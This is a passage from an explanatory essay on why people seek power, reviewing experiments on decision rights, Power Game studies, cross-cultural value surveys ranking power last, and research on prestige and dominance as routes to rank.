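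If the agent runs the project, he will probably choose his own preferred version, but the principal pays nothing for effort. If he puts in an effort of 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which again averages 136. A principal who cares only about her average winnings should therefore hand over the project to any agent who will put in at least 40.

The researchers asked principals to name the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand over the project, without knowing what the agent had chosen. Suppose this principal says 60. An agent who puts in 60 would give her a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100, which is worth 154 on average. By naming 60, she shows that she considers this no better than running the project herself for an average of 136. She seems to be giving up 18 points on average to make the decision herself.

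She might have other reasons, such as her attitude to risk or concern about what the agent earns. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers therefore showed each principal the same gambles again, with the same payments to another person but no mention of projects or agents. They asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each gamble, known as its "certainty equivalent". Suppose she says 125 points for the gamble that came from keeping control and 145 for the one that came from handing it over. Both answers already reflect her feelings about risk and other people's earnings. But in the game she treated the two gambles as equally good, so being in charge must have been worth the 20-point difference to her, or 16% of 125.

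The results were close to this invented case. Among 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, the gambles they got by handing over control were worth 16.7% more on average than those they got by keeping it. About 83% put a positive value on deciding, and 16% a negative value. When the researchers doubled all the payments, the value of deciding roughly doubled too, so people were giving up more than a token sum for the pleasure of being in charge.

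The players never had to say that they liked control, so a wish to look good is less likely to explain the results than it would be in a questionnaire. They also played for real money, earning an average of 75 Swiss francs for a session of two to three hours.

The principals paid less for control in rounds where the agent wanted something different than in rounds where the two players' interests were closer. Some political scientists hold that power requires a conflict of interests, in which one person prevails over another. If the principals had enjoyed prevailing, they should have paid the most when the agent disagreed with them. The result helps to separate influence from autonomy because it counts against a pleasure in winning. But it doesn't show what the principals did enjoy, since keeping the project let a principal make her own choice, affect the agent's earnings and stop the agent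 from affecting hers, all at once.

### Interference, power or self-reliance

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) tried to measure how much people value each of these separately. In their terms, a player has freedom if her preferences shape what she gets, and power if they shape what somebody else gets. She experiences interference if another person's preferences shape what she gets.

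In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne played in pairs. One player in each pair could bid for the right to choose a card that determined what both of them earned. In a typical round, the bidder earned 75 points from a good card and 25 from a bad one. If she won, she could see which card was good for her and would get 75, minus a fee. If she lost, the other player chose a card to suit himself without knowing which one suited her, so she had an even chance of 75 or 25.

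Losing was worth 50 points on average, so winning was worth 25 more to someone neutral about risk. The computer drew the fee at random, and bidders paid that fee rather than their own bid, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the right was worth to them. The researchers measured each person's attitude to risk with a separate set of gambles. On average, people bid about 11 points more than their attitude to risk could explain, or roughly 20% of the 50 points at stake.

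To find out why, the researchers removed the possible attractions of winning one at a time. In some rounds, the other player received 70 points whichever card the winner picked, so winning gave no power over that player. People bid about the same. In a version with different participants, the winner had only one card to take, and it was always good for the winner. Winning now gave neither freedom nor power, only protection from the other player's choice. People overbid by about as much as before, so Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that most of them wanted the decision right because they disliked interference.

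They report that dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of bidders. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 77% comes from the one-card version, which had only 22 bidders to analyse and a design that had already ruled out freedom and power as explanations. The 56% comes from the two-card versions, where a liking for freedom and a dislike of interference predict the same bids.

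The strongest evidence comes from comparing the versions. Among the 64 bidders whom the interference explanation fitted best, overbidding in one round averaged about 19 points. It was only 0.3 points lower with a single card, but that difference had a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a liking for freedom could still account for nearly half of the overbidding.

The test of power was also rather weak. Winners never learned which card the other player preferred, so they didn't know whether they were helping or hurting him. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge that someone who likes power might not find this very satisfying.

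Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, reached a different answer. They repeated Bartling's game in France and Japan, but replaced some of the agents with a computer program. A principal who keeps control from a program has no person to dominate or escape. In another version, the program decided for a human who only collected the earnings, so principals could have power over a person without risking human interference.

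People in both countries paid to keep control. Self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision, was the only motive that made a significant difference. Neither the desire for power nor the desire for freedom from another person's interference had a measurable effect.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people's wish to carry out a decision they have already made may displace their dislike of interference. That would fit both experiments, because bidders in the single-card game had no decision of their own to carry out and still paid to keep the other player from deciding. This explanation is a guess that only an experiment including both situations could test. The two teams agree that a liking for power was not an important motive, but neither let people pay to control only someone else's outcomes, which would test this more directly.

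### When the wish for power runs out

Hobbes thought the desire for power ends only in death. If most people want power mainly for autonomy, that desire can end once they have enough control over their own lives. It can also end without their gaining any power, because there are other ways to become independent.

The rule p(B + I − H) > C shows why this matters. The staff nurse who was considering the head post rated its value to her other goals, B, at 10. Suppose 4 of those points came from control over her own hours. If an agency offers her the same control, the head post no longer adds it, and B falls to 6. The attempt is now worth 0.5 × (6 + 2 − 6) = 1, which is less than C, 2, so she doesn't apply, even though her goals and her feeling about being in charge haven't changed.

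Self-employment is the best-documented alternative. *Explaining Entrepreneurial Status and Success from Personality* cites earlier research in which entrepreneurs had a stronger need for autonomy than other occupational groups and often gave it as a reason for starting a business. Bartling and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which entrepreneurs gave up earnings to work for themselves, and one from 2004 that found something similar among scientists. Lower earnings alone don't prove that people are giving up money for autonomy, since some founders overestimate their future profits. A successful founder may also end up managing employees and having less free time than they do.

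Savings should have a similar effect. A nurse with a year's pay in the bank can refuse a bad rota and look for another job, so she has less need to become the manager who writes it. This follows from the argument about autonomy, but the experiments on power and choice did not test it.

Employers can also provide autonomy directly. Cooper describes a survey of 1,380 staff at 230 community health centres in Taiwan, in which people with more autonomy were more satisfied and less likely to leave. Good workplaces may offer both autonomy and better pay, so the survey can't show how much of the difference was due to autonomy.

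None of these alternatives would satisfy a nurse who wants safer handovers on the whole ward, or the minority of people who prefer managing a team even at the same pay. Such alternatives also depend on the security that Hobbes's modest neighbours lacked, since savings and a small business are of little use where officials can seize them at will.

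## How many people value power for its own sake?

In the experiments on decision rights, the player who kept the decision had her own money at stake. To test whether people value influence by itself, researchers need a decision that affects only other people's pay, apart from any fee the decision-maker pays to make it. Economists have designed several games like this, and in each one some participants paid to decide what a stranger would receive. Estimates of how many people enjoy this range from about a third to more than four-fifths.

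### The Power Game

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman 2017; journal version 2020) introduced the Power Game, which was played by 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. Player A makes all the decisions for herself and an anonymous partner, player B. If A does nothing, both receive $12.30. Alternatively, A can set B's pay at any amount from $0 to $16.30. This cost A up to $2 of her own $12.30, depending on the round. In one round it was free, and in another A received 25 cents for doing so.

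Suppose A pays $1 and gives B $16.30. She may have enjoyed deciding, or she may be generous and willing to give up a dollar so that a stranger gets four more. The second part of the game separates these motives. A chooses between the result of her earlier decision, $11.30 for herself and $16.30 for B, and an equal split of $12.30 each. If she is generous, she should choose the first again, because it still costs her a dollar and gives B four more. If she paid because she wanted to set the amount herself, she should take the equal split, because giving up the dollar no longer lets her do that.

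In the first part, 64% of the students paid at least once. When they later saw the outcomes they had paid for as fixed offers, they turned down 55% of them. Pikulina and Tergiman then sorted the 178 students who had a clear cut-off price in both parts:

| What the student seemed to want | Share |
|---|---|
| Only her own pay ("standard" preferences) | 47.8% |
| Power, whatever the other player received | 27.5% |
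| A particular outcome for the other player | 11.2% |
| Both the outcome and power | 4.5% |
| The outcome, but without having power | 3.4% |
| To avoid power, whatever the other player received | 0.6% |
| Unclear | 5.1% |

Pikulina and Tergiman report that about 36% of these students had preferences about power in some form. That includes the 4% who disliked it, so 32% valued it.

The students who wanted power alone would pay an average of $1.08 for it, almost 9% of their $12.30. They gave the other player an average of $9.91, so he would usually have done better if they had left him alone. Most of them paid to decide again when they repeated the first part of the game, but fewer than a third of those who did gave the same amounts as before. Among the students who cared about the outcome, 91% always gave the maximum. The first group's behaviour is hard to explain as either kindness or spite.

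Pikulina and Tergiman also changed the game to see what these students were paying for. In one version, A could give B at most $12.30, so she could only leave his pay alone or cut it. Of the 48 new students with clear cut-off prices, 10 would still pay for power alone, but only 60 cents on average. In another version, a charity took B's place, and only 2 of 50 students paid for power. In a third, A could pay to have a computer set B's amount at random, and only 1 of 47 did so for the sake of power.

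The charity version helps to rule out boredom and a general liking for choice, because it offered the same range of amounts and just as much to do. Because only 50 students took part, the true share could be as high as about 14%, but that is only half the share in the main experiment. The computer version may explain why neither Neri and Rommeswinkel nor Ferreira and colleagues found a liking for power. In their experiments, players could affect other people's chances but couldn't decide exactly what anyone received.

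In the second part of the Power Game, A still decides which of two amounts B will get, so she has some power in both parts. The game can therefore show whether people will pay for more power, but not whether they would pay to have any.

### Choosing between equally good outcomes

Gomez-Martinez and Herz compared having power with having none. For example, a head nurse might think neither of two rotas is better. If she would still give up something to choose one herself rather than let a colleague choose, she must value making the choice.

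Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people online in June 2023, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. They first had to find two outcomes that each participant liked equally, so they asked participants to choose ten times between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the other gave 3,000 to one stranger and an amount that varied between choices to the second. If a participant accepted the unequal payment when the second stranger got 1,600 but refused it at 1,400, a computer program would try amounts in between until it found the one at which she liked both payments equally, perhaps 1,500.

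The researchers then introduced two new strangers and offered the participant the same pair of outcomes, in this case 2,000 points each or 3,000 for one and 1,500 for the other. She could choose between them or leave the choice to another participant. Choosing cost her up to 500 points in some rounds and earned her up to 500 in others. She also received 2,000 points (£1.67) whatever anyone chose for the strangers, so she had no autonomy to protect. She chose in private, so she couldn't gain status.

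The program couldn't find a point of balance for 286 people. Of the remaining 1,514, 41.4% gave up an average of 163.5 points, or 14 pence, to choose. Another 39.8% would give up nothing either way, and 18.8% gave up an average bonus of 93.9 points, or 8 pence, to avoid choosing. Men and women did not differ. Across these three groups, the right to choose was worth 49.9 points on average, or about 4 pence.

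The result depends on the participant valuing the two outcomes equally. If the program's estimate of where she did so was wrong, she would prefer one outcome and have an ordinary reason to want to choose. Gomez-Martinez and Herz therefore looked separately at the 1,005 people whose early choices were fully consistent. The average value of choosing fell only from 49.9 to 43.9 points, so such errors account for little of that value.

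Some people may like making choices no matter whom they affect. In *The value of decision-making power in social decisions* (Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch, 2020), 70 people could divide 200 points among themselves and three others, either equally or by taking 90, giving 90 to a partner and leaving 10 for each of the other two. About half gave up points to make this decision themselves rather than let their partner make it. People who kept this decision also tended to keep a useless one, picking three numbers on a die. This general liking for choice may be part of what Gomez-Martinez and Herz measured, though the charity version of the Power Game suggests that it isn't the main part.

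### People who pay not to choose

Almost a fifth of participants in six countries gave up money to avoid choosing for others, compared with 4% in the Power Game. In the study by Hausfeld and colleagues, more than 85% of participants never paid to hand over the decision, and the few who did were inconsistent.

The sums of money involved could explain some of the gap. In the first part of Pikulina and Tergiman's game, students could show a dislike of power only by turning down an offer of 25 cents to decide, and 272 of the 288 accepted it. In the later study, people gave up an average of only 8 pence, or roughly 10 US cents, to avoid choosing. A dislike that small would not make someone refuse 25 cents. But 25 cents was a smaller share of a student's earnings than 8 pence was of the later participants' £1.67, so the difference in sums is at most part of the explanation.

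The choice was also different, because Gomez-Martinez and Herz deliberately gave each participant two outcomes she had no preference between. Some people have no preference because they don't care what happens, but others may be torn because they dislike both leaving one stranger with less and wasting points. A head nurse who is torn between two rotas may be glad to let a colleague decide, even if she enjoys deciding when she knows what she wants. Hausfeld and colleagues similarly found that people who sometimes chose the equal split and sometimes the selfish one handed over the decision more often than people who always chose the same way.

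The rule p(B + I − H) > C helps show what the payments measure. Anyone who pays gets to choose, so p is 1. She considers neither outcome better, so B is 0, and C is the price. The rule then reduces to I − H > C. Someone who gives up 8 pence to avoid choosing may dislike having power over strangers (a negative I) or being responsible for one of them getting less (a higher H). Gomez-Martinez and Herz count both as an aversion to power, and we can't tell from their data how many of the 18.8% belong in each group.

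### Political attitudes

After the game, Gomez-Martinez and Herz asked participants about politics. People who paid more to choose were more favourable to army rule and to a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections, and less favourable to democracy. Their views on government by experts were no different from other people's. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of how strongly someone prefers some groups to rank above others. They were also more conservative on social and economic issues, and more likely to say that large income differences are needed as incentives.

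These links remained when the researchers controlled for country, age, gender, income, education and broad personality traits, but they are weak. Differences in how much people would pay to choose account for about 1% or less of the variation in support for a strong leader. Participants who paid to choose still rated democracy well above rule by a strong leader or the army. They also reported slightly less interest in politics than others, although this difference wasn't reliable among people whose choices were fully consistent.

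The payments were also only weakly related to how much people said they wanted power. Those who paid to choose scored higher on a questionnaire about power motives, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for personality and background. They suggest that such questionnaires measure both the wish for power itself and the wish for what it brings. Payments would then be a third measure that barely agrees with the other two, questionnaires and picture stories.

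People who paid more to choose cared less about equality between the strangers. The design may have produced some of this link. Someone who cares only about the total is equally happy with 2,000 points for each stranger or 3,000 for one and 1,000 for the other, so her choice changes both strangers' pay by 1,000 points. Someone who won't let either stranger lose anything is equally happy with 2,000 each or 3,000 for one and 2,000 for the other, so she has less power to buy because her choice changes only one stranger's pay. Pikulina and Tergiman found that people paid less when they had a narrower range of amounts to choose from, so we would expect her to offer less even if she liked power just as much. The links with political attitudes are less open to this objection, because most of them remained when the researchers controlled for views on equality.

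### Options and recognition

In an experiment with 193 students at the University of Arizona, Gidseg tested whether people enjoy the options that power gives them or the recognition that comes with it. Both players again started with $12.30, but player A could spend up to $2 on power, and each dollar widened the range of changes she could make to B's pay.

In one round, for example, every dollar lets A raise or lower B's pay by up to $2. If she spends $1 and then raises his pay by 50 cents, she needed only 25 cents and wasted the other 75 on options she didn't use. *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026) reports that 49% of students bought more power than they needed for the outcome they chose. Some of this may be carelessness, but the students had to pass a quiz on the rules, and the screen showed them the highest and lowest amounts they could choose.

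Gidseg also ran a version in which A could change only B's "points", which were worth nothing, and many students still paid real money to do so. The 28% who never lowered their partner's pay in the money game bought about as much power over points as over money, so they weren't paying only to help. They also preferred the option of raising a partner's points over that of lowering them. In the money game, another 37% raised their partner's pay in some rounds and lowered it in others, while 10% only lowered it. The remaining 24% bought power once or never.

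To test whether recognition makes power attractive, Gidseg varied what the players knew. Some students knew that their decisions would count, and others that they had only an even chance of counting. Some partners later saw the instructions and A's decision, while others learned only that somebody had influenced their earnings. Neither difference had a measurable effect on how much power students bought. The results rule out moderate effects, but Gidseg warns that the changes may have been too slight to give people a sense of recognition. Recognition could still attract people to a real post, because a head nurse sees the people who know about her decisions every day, whereas the partner who learned of A's decision was a stranger in a later session.

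In all, 86% of students behaved as if they valued power for its own sake by at least one of Gidseg's tests. This figure isn't comparable with the others:

| Study | Participants counted | Valued power | Disliked power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikulina and Tergiman | 178 US students | 32% | 4% |
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | 1,514 adults in six countries | 41% | 19% |
| Gidseg | 193 US students | 86%, by at least one test | Very few |

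The more tests people take, the more likely they are to pass one out of curiosity or by mistake. Some may also have bought worthless points to fill time in an hour-long session. The gap between 32% and 41% is easier to explain, since Pikulina and Tergiman could detect only people who would pay at least 25 cents for power, while Gomez-Martinez and Herz could detect a preference worth less than a penny. A third to two-fifths is therefore the more believable range, and even that includes many people who like power only slightly.

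### From pennies to careers

The 14 pence that people paid to choose was 8.2% of their £1.67. A nurse on £40,000 a year who gave up the same share of her salary to run the ward would earn £3,280 less, but there is no evidence that the percentage applies to salaries. In Bartling and colleagues' game, players valued deciding more when the stakes were higher, but the decision also affected their own earnings, and even the higher payments were small compared with a salary.

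Gomez-Martinez and Herz think their estimate is probably too low, because power in real life involves much more than dividing points between two strangers. That is plausible for the intrinsic value of power, but real posts also have burdens that the games leave out. A participant chooses in seconds, and the stranger who gets less can't complain to her or refuse to speak to her afterwards. The staff nurse in the earlier example valued being in charge at 2 and put the burden of the head post at 6. If the post did nothing for her other goals, it would be worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her, and she would turn it down if the managers offered it. She could still be one of the 41% who paid to choose, because the games don't include that burden.

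The participants are another reason for caution. They were American undergraduates or people aged 55 and under who had signed up for paid online studies, and few of them are likely to run hospitals or ministries. The results also varied by country. People in all six valued choosing on average, but the average in Mexico was more than three times that in the United States.

The games in these experiments kept autonomy out of the decision, so they can't show whether people want influence or autonomy more. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding by Lammers and his colleagues that people want power mainly for autonomy. Someone may enjoy influence and still give it up if she has to choose between managing a team and controlling her own time. In the six-country study, 59% of participants either paid nothing to choose for others or paid to avoid it, which fits the idea that most people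 who want power want it for something else.

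## How does power rank among people's values across cultures?

Researchers have asked people in more than sixty countries how much power matters to them as a guiding principle in life, compared with other things they care about. On average, power comes last. These surveys cover a broader question than economic games, which measure what people will give up for a little power over a stranger's pay.

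### Ten values in a circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the leading theory of values in 1992. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He argued that people everywhere have biological needs, must coordinate with one another and depend on their groups' survival, and he derived ten values from these requirements.

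| Value | Goal | Some of the survey's items |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Social status, and control over people and resources | Social power, authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Ambitious, successful, influential |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, choosing own goals |
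| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Helpful, honest, responsible |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Devout, humble |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Politeness, obedient |
| Security | Safety and stability | Family security, social order |

Schwartz's "power" is broader than control over outcomes that matter to others, because it includes status. It is also narrower, because he classes being influential as achievement. His "self-direction" is close to autonomy but also covers curiosity and creativity.

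The values form a circle in the order of the table, with security next to power. People can often serve neighbouring values with the same action. A head nurse who wins a bigger budget for her ward may gain both power and achievement. Universalism and benevolence lie across the circle from power. If the nurse's extra money comes from a hospice that needs it more, she acts against universalism.

Researchers test this theory by mapping values so that two are close together if people who prioritize one tend to prioritize the other. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) drew such a map from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and the values fell in exactly the predicted order.

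### From ratings to priorities

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate each item from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), with 0 for "not important" and 3 for "important". Because teenagers and people with little schooling found this too abstract, Schwartz wrote a second questionnaire with short portraits, such as one of a person who wants to be wealthy. People rate how much each portrait is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

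Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers "centre" the answers by subtracting each person's average rating from each of her scores. Suppose a nurse's answers to the portraits give these scores: benevolence 5.5; self-direction, universalism and security 5; conformity and hedonism 4.5; achievement and tradition 4; stimulation 3.5; and power 3. Her average is 4.4, so her centred score is 1.1 for benevolence and −1.4 for power. A colleague who also scores 3 for power but averages only 3.2 has a centred power score of −0.2. Both women said the power-seekers in the portraits were "a little like me", but power is a much lower priority for the nurse than for her colleague.

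Critics of centring argue that a person's average rating is meaningful, since someone who rates everything highly may really care about more things. But centring subtracts the same number from all of a person's scores, which doesn't change their order, so this dispute doesn't affect whether power comes last.

### Last in three kinds of sample

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared the values of adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations. Each sample's ratings were centred on 4, roughly the international average.

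| Sample | Power's mean | Power's rank | Next-lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 13 nations | 2.35 | 10th of 10 | Tradition, 2.85 | Benevolence, 4.72 |
| Teachers, 56 nations | 2.38 | 10th of 10 | Stimulation, 2.92 | Benevolence, 4.68 |
| Students, 54 nations | 2.39 | 10th of 10 | Tradition, 2.73 | Benevolence, 4.59 |

A mean of about 2.4 is a little below "important" and well above "opposed to my principles", so people on average seem to regard power as a minor concern rather than something to reject.

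The adult samples were meant to be representative, but their quality varied. France's covered 2,339 people across the country, while China's consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai. The adults' results closely matched those of the teachers and students, which makes it less likely that odd sampling produced them.

In 83% of the samples, the ratings of the ten values correlated at 0.80 or more with the common ranking. That is strong agreement about the list as a whole, but a country's ratings could correlate at 0.80 without power being last. Teachers' ratings of power varied enough between countries that teachers in some countries probably rated it above stimulation or tradition. American students rated power unusually highly, at 2.67, but it was still their lowest-rated value.

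The clearest exceptions to the common ranking were the black African samples and the students in Fiji and the Philippines, who put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance.

### Newer surveys

The revised portrait questionnaire, which Schwartz and Cieciuch used in the 49 groups between 2017 and 2020, divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. It measures power over people (being the one who tells others what to do, for example) separately from power through resources (such as having the power that money can bring). Power over people ranked last, with a median centred score of −1.40, and power through resources ranked second to last, at −1.33. The next lowest was tradition at −0.72, and the highest was caring for people close to oneself at 0.79.

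Freedom to decide one's own actions ranked third, at 0.60, two points above power over people on a six-point scale. This fits the finding by Lammers and his colleagues that people want autonomy more than influence.

Power scored low in most of the groups, not just a few unusual ones. Three-quarters of the groups scored −0.99 or lower on power through resources, and three-quarters scored −0.94 or higher on tradition. But most of the samples were convenience samples, made up of whoever the local researchers could recruit.

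The European Social Survey uses a more careful method, described in *The Human Values Scale* (2023). Every two years, interviewers visit about 1,500 randomly selected people in each participating country. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) used more than 92,000 of these interviews, from the 2012 and 2014 rounds, to study individuals rather than averages. They created an ideal profile for each of the ten values, ranking that value first and the others by their distance from it around the circle. They then assigned each person to the profile closest to their answers. The share of people who matched the power profile ranged from 0.1% to 1.9% across countries and was highest in Russia.

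Fewer than 2% of Europeans fit the power profile, but more may put power first, because to fit the profile people must also rank self-direction and universalism at the bottom. Someone who put power first but otherwise followed the common ranking would have a correlation of about zero with the profile, and would be among the roughly 30% of people whom Witte and colleagues could not classify.

More recent results give little information about power in particular. Casanova's *Human Values* found that the top of the ranking changed in 13 EU countries between 2002 and 2018. Socially excluded people were more likely to leave the value questions unanswered, so even random samples may under-represent those with the least power. The University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025) reports that complete 2023/24 data from 31 countries are available, so researchers can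 check whether power's position has changed.

### Do managers rank power higher?

In *A 21st Century Assessment of Values across the Global Workforce*, Ralston, Egri and colleagues surveyed managers and other business professionals in 50 societies between 2000 and 2008. Power ranked last of the ten values in a little over half of the societies. Tradition ranked last in most of the others, including Germany and China. So even people who chose business careers seldom call power a leading principle in their lives, though the study included no other workers for comparison.

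*Social Position and Personal Versus Social Focus* (Cisłak, Wójcik and Białobrzeska, 2022) compared the values of managers and other workers, using the European Social Survey's 2012 data on 48,105 people in 29 countries, including 3,359 managers. Managers gave somewhat higher priority than most other workers to "self-enhancement", a combined score for power, achievement and hedonism. The differences were small, and even between managers and cleaners, the gap associated with managers' feeling of higher social rank was about 0.07 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Managers did not differ reliably from professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

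Because the score combines three values, the managers might care more about success or pleasure and no more about power. The data also can't show whether people who value self-enhancement apply for management jobs more often or win promotion more easily, or whether the job changes what they value. Cisłak and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Because the survey asked everyone only once, they recommend following people over time, as the telephone company study did for the implicit power motive.

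### Why power might come last

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that parents, teachers and leaders encourage the values that help groups function. Above all, members have to cooperate with the people closest to them. They also need reasons to work and solve problems, and some freedom to satisfy their own desires, or they will stop contributing.

On this account, benevolence ranks first because it supports cooperation even when no one is watching. Self-direction ranks high because it makes people inventive and satisfies them with little harm to others. Pleasure and excitement rank low because they do little for the group, though they usually do no harm. Power ranks lowest because pursuing it often means exploiting or harming others. Schwartz and Bardi think societies still have to allow some striving for power, both to motivate people and to justify the hierarchies that all societies have. Groups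 can also restrain dominant individuals directly, but they have less need to monitor people who have learned not to value dominance.

Schwartz and Bardi offer this explanation as plausible rather than proven. It has some support from the finding that countries outside Africa were hardly more similar to their neighbours than to the world as a whole, which makes it unlikely that the agreement comes mainly from neighbours copying one another. But they already knew the ranking when they devised the explanation, and its three requirements are flexible enough to fit several different rankings. For example, they attribute the African results to household size. They argue that obedience to rules matters more than independence in homes of more than ten people with little privacy, which could be true, but they did not test it.

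Another explanation comes from self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, close relationships and autonomy satisfy basic psychological needs, while money, fame and power do not satisfy people directly. If so, power would rank low even if no one discouraged it. But the players who paid for power in the economic games seem to have enjoyed it directly.

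### Can the ranking be trusted?

If societies discourage the wish for power, people may also learn to hide it. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in a 1997 study in Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favorably did not consistently rate the top-ranked values higher than others did. They also cite evidence that people's values are related to their behavior, including how they vote and whether they cooperate.

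Both replies concern differences between people, but power's rank depends on the average rating. If everyone rated power one point too low, the ratings would still show no link with a tendency to describe oneself flatteringly, and they would predict behaviour just as well. But under-reporting would have to be fairly large to explain all of power's low rank. In the adult samples, power would need another half a point to tie with tradition and a point and a half to reach achievement, which is sixth. Some under-reporting is likely, and power's true rank could well be ninth or eighth, but that is still far from the top.

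Another objection is that the items describe power crudely. "Authority" and "wealth" may suggest a bully or a show-off, while more respectable reasons for wanting a position count towards other values. A nurse who wants to run the ward well might choose "responsible", which counts as benevolence, or "influential", which counts as achievement.

Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the choice of items mattered by randomly splitting each value's items into two halves, twenty times. The two halves gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.84, and in most splits power moved by no more than one place. But both halves came from the same list, so the test can't show how power would rank if it were described more favorably. The revised questionnaire can't show this either, because its portraits of power over people are all about getting others to obey. The objection is therefore largely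 right. The surveys show that people give low priority to dominance and wealth, but they don't measure the wish to lead a group and take responsibility for it.

People who rank power low as a value may still find it useful as a means to other goals. The surveys measure guiding principles, and people do many useful things, such as filing tax returns, that few would call guiding principles. In the inequality p(B + I − H) > C, a low rating for power suggests that I, its intrinsic value, is small for many people. The rating doesn't measure B, what power would do for their other goals.

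There is some evidence that people rate power as more important where it is more useful. Ralston and colleagues found that managers rated power as more important in poorer, less democratic and worse-governed societies, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.46 in absolute value. This fits Hobbes's argument about insecurity. But these societies differ in many other ways, and the managers may simply have grown up with more respect for hierarchy.

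The circle of values suggests one reason why people might avoid power even as a means to other goals. If gaining power often harms others, it conflicts strongly with the values of someone who puts benevolence first. How much it conflicts depends on the post, and a head nurse can often help her colleagues more than she harms them. A nurse who applies for that post because she wants safer handovers could therefore give the same answers in a value survey as one who never applies.

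## How do people gain rank, and how do groups resist those who seek it?

Seeking power often means harming other people, which may be why so few people place it high among their values. But the amount of harm depends a lot on how people seek it. On a ward without a head nurse, the staff might follow one colleague because she knows what to do when a patient stops breathing, and another because she makes life miserable for anyone who crosses her. Both nurses have high rank, which here means more influence over the group than most members have. Psychologists call the skilled nurse's route to rank prestige and the bully's route dominance.

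### Fear and learning

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that prestige and dominance have separate evolutionary origins. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues set out the argument in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). Dominance came first. Many animals fight over food and mates, and an animal that is likely to lose can avoid injury by giving way. Once the animals know who gives way to whom, they fight less. People also threaten one another, but more often with dismissal or humiliation than with violence.

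People gain prestige when others want to learn from them. Humans rely heavily on copying one another, and copying a good hunter teaches a learner more than copying a poor one. But a learner has to get close enough to watch, and the best hunters attract many learners. Henrich and Gil-White argued that learners compete for access by deferring to the hunter. They show him respect and go along with his wishes, sometimes even when they disagree.

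A junior nurse may defer both to a senior colleague who is skilled and to one who is a bully, but she seeks out the first and avoids the second. She would have no reason to defer to the bully if the bully could no longer hurt anyone.

Some experimental evidence supports the part of the theory about learning. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes a study in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom the bystanders ignored. Children seem to use other people's attention to decide whom to copy, though this doesn't show that deference evolved as something learners give in return for teaching. Prestige can also turn into power. In Melanesia, "big men" attract followers through skill and wealth, organize the followers' work and share out the surplus, and some go on to exploit the people who admired them.

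Dominance and prestige are strategies rather than types of person, so one person can use both. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a schoolteacher who controls some pupils through rewards and punishments, while others defer to her because they respect her knowledge.

### Strangers planning for a crash on the moon

Before this theory, psychologists disagreed about how people gain influence. Some argued that groups give it only to members who seem competent and generous, so bullying doesn't work. Others thought that human hierarchies, like those of other animals, depend on threats. Cheng and colleagues tested whether both ways of gaining influence could work in the same group.

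Researchers put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 objects, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if it scored well. Afterwards, the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her".

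The researchers measured influence in three ways. They asked the other group members, asked two assistants who had watched the recordings, and compared each student's private ranking with the group's. If a student put the signal flares fourth and the group put them ninth, the difference was 5. They added up the differences for all 15 objects and counted a smaller total as more influence. The table shows how strongly students' dominance and prestige, as rated by their groups, correlated with influence and liking.

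| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, in the group's opinion | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, in the observers' opinion | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, in the group's opinion | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Liking, in the observers' opinion | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige both worked as routes to rank, about equally well for men and women. Groups liked their prestigious members a good deal and were roughly neutral about the dominant ones. Only the observers tended to see dominant members as unpopular. Being liked made no difference to how closely the group's ranking matched a student's own.

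The high correlations at the top of the table come from ratings the students gave after the discussion, so a student who had got her way may have seemed more forceful or admirable in retrospect. The comparison of rankings avoids this problem, but its correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between students. It is also flawed because a student with a very ordinary private ranking could end up close to the group's ranking without speaking.

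I also doubt that people in these groups felt much fear. The average dominance rating was 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, and no one in the room could dismiss or punish anyone else. The results are good evidence that pushy people gain influence among strangers, but weaker evidence that people gain it by intimidating others.

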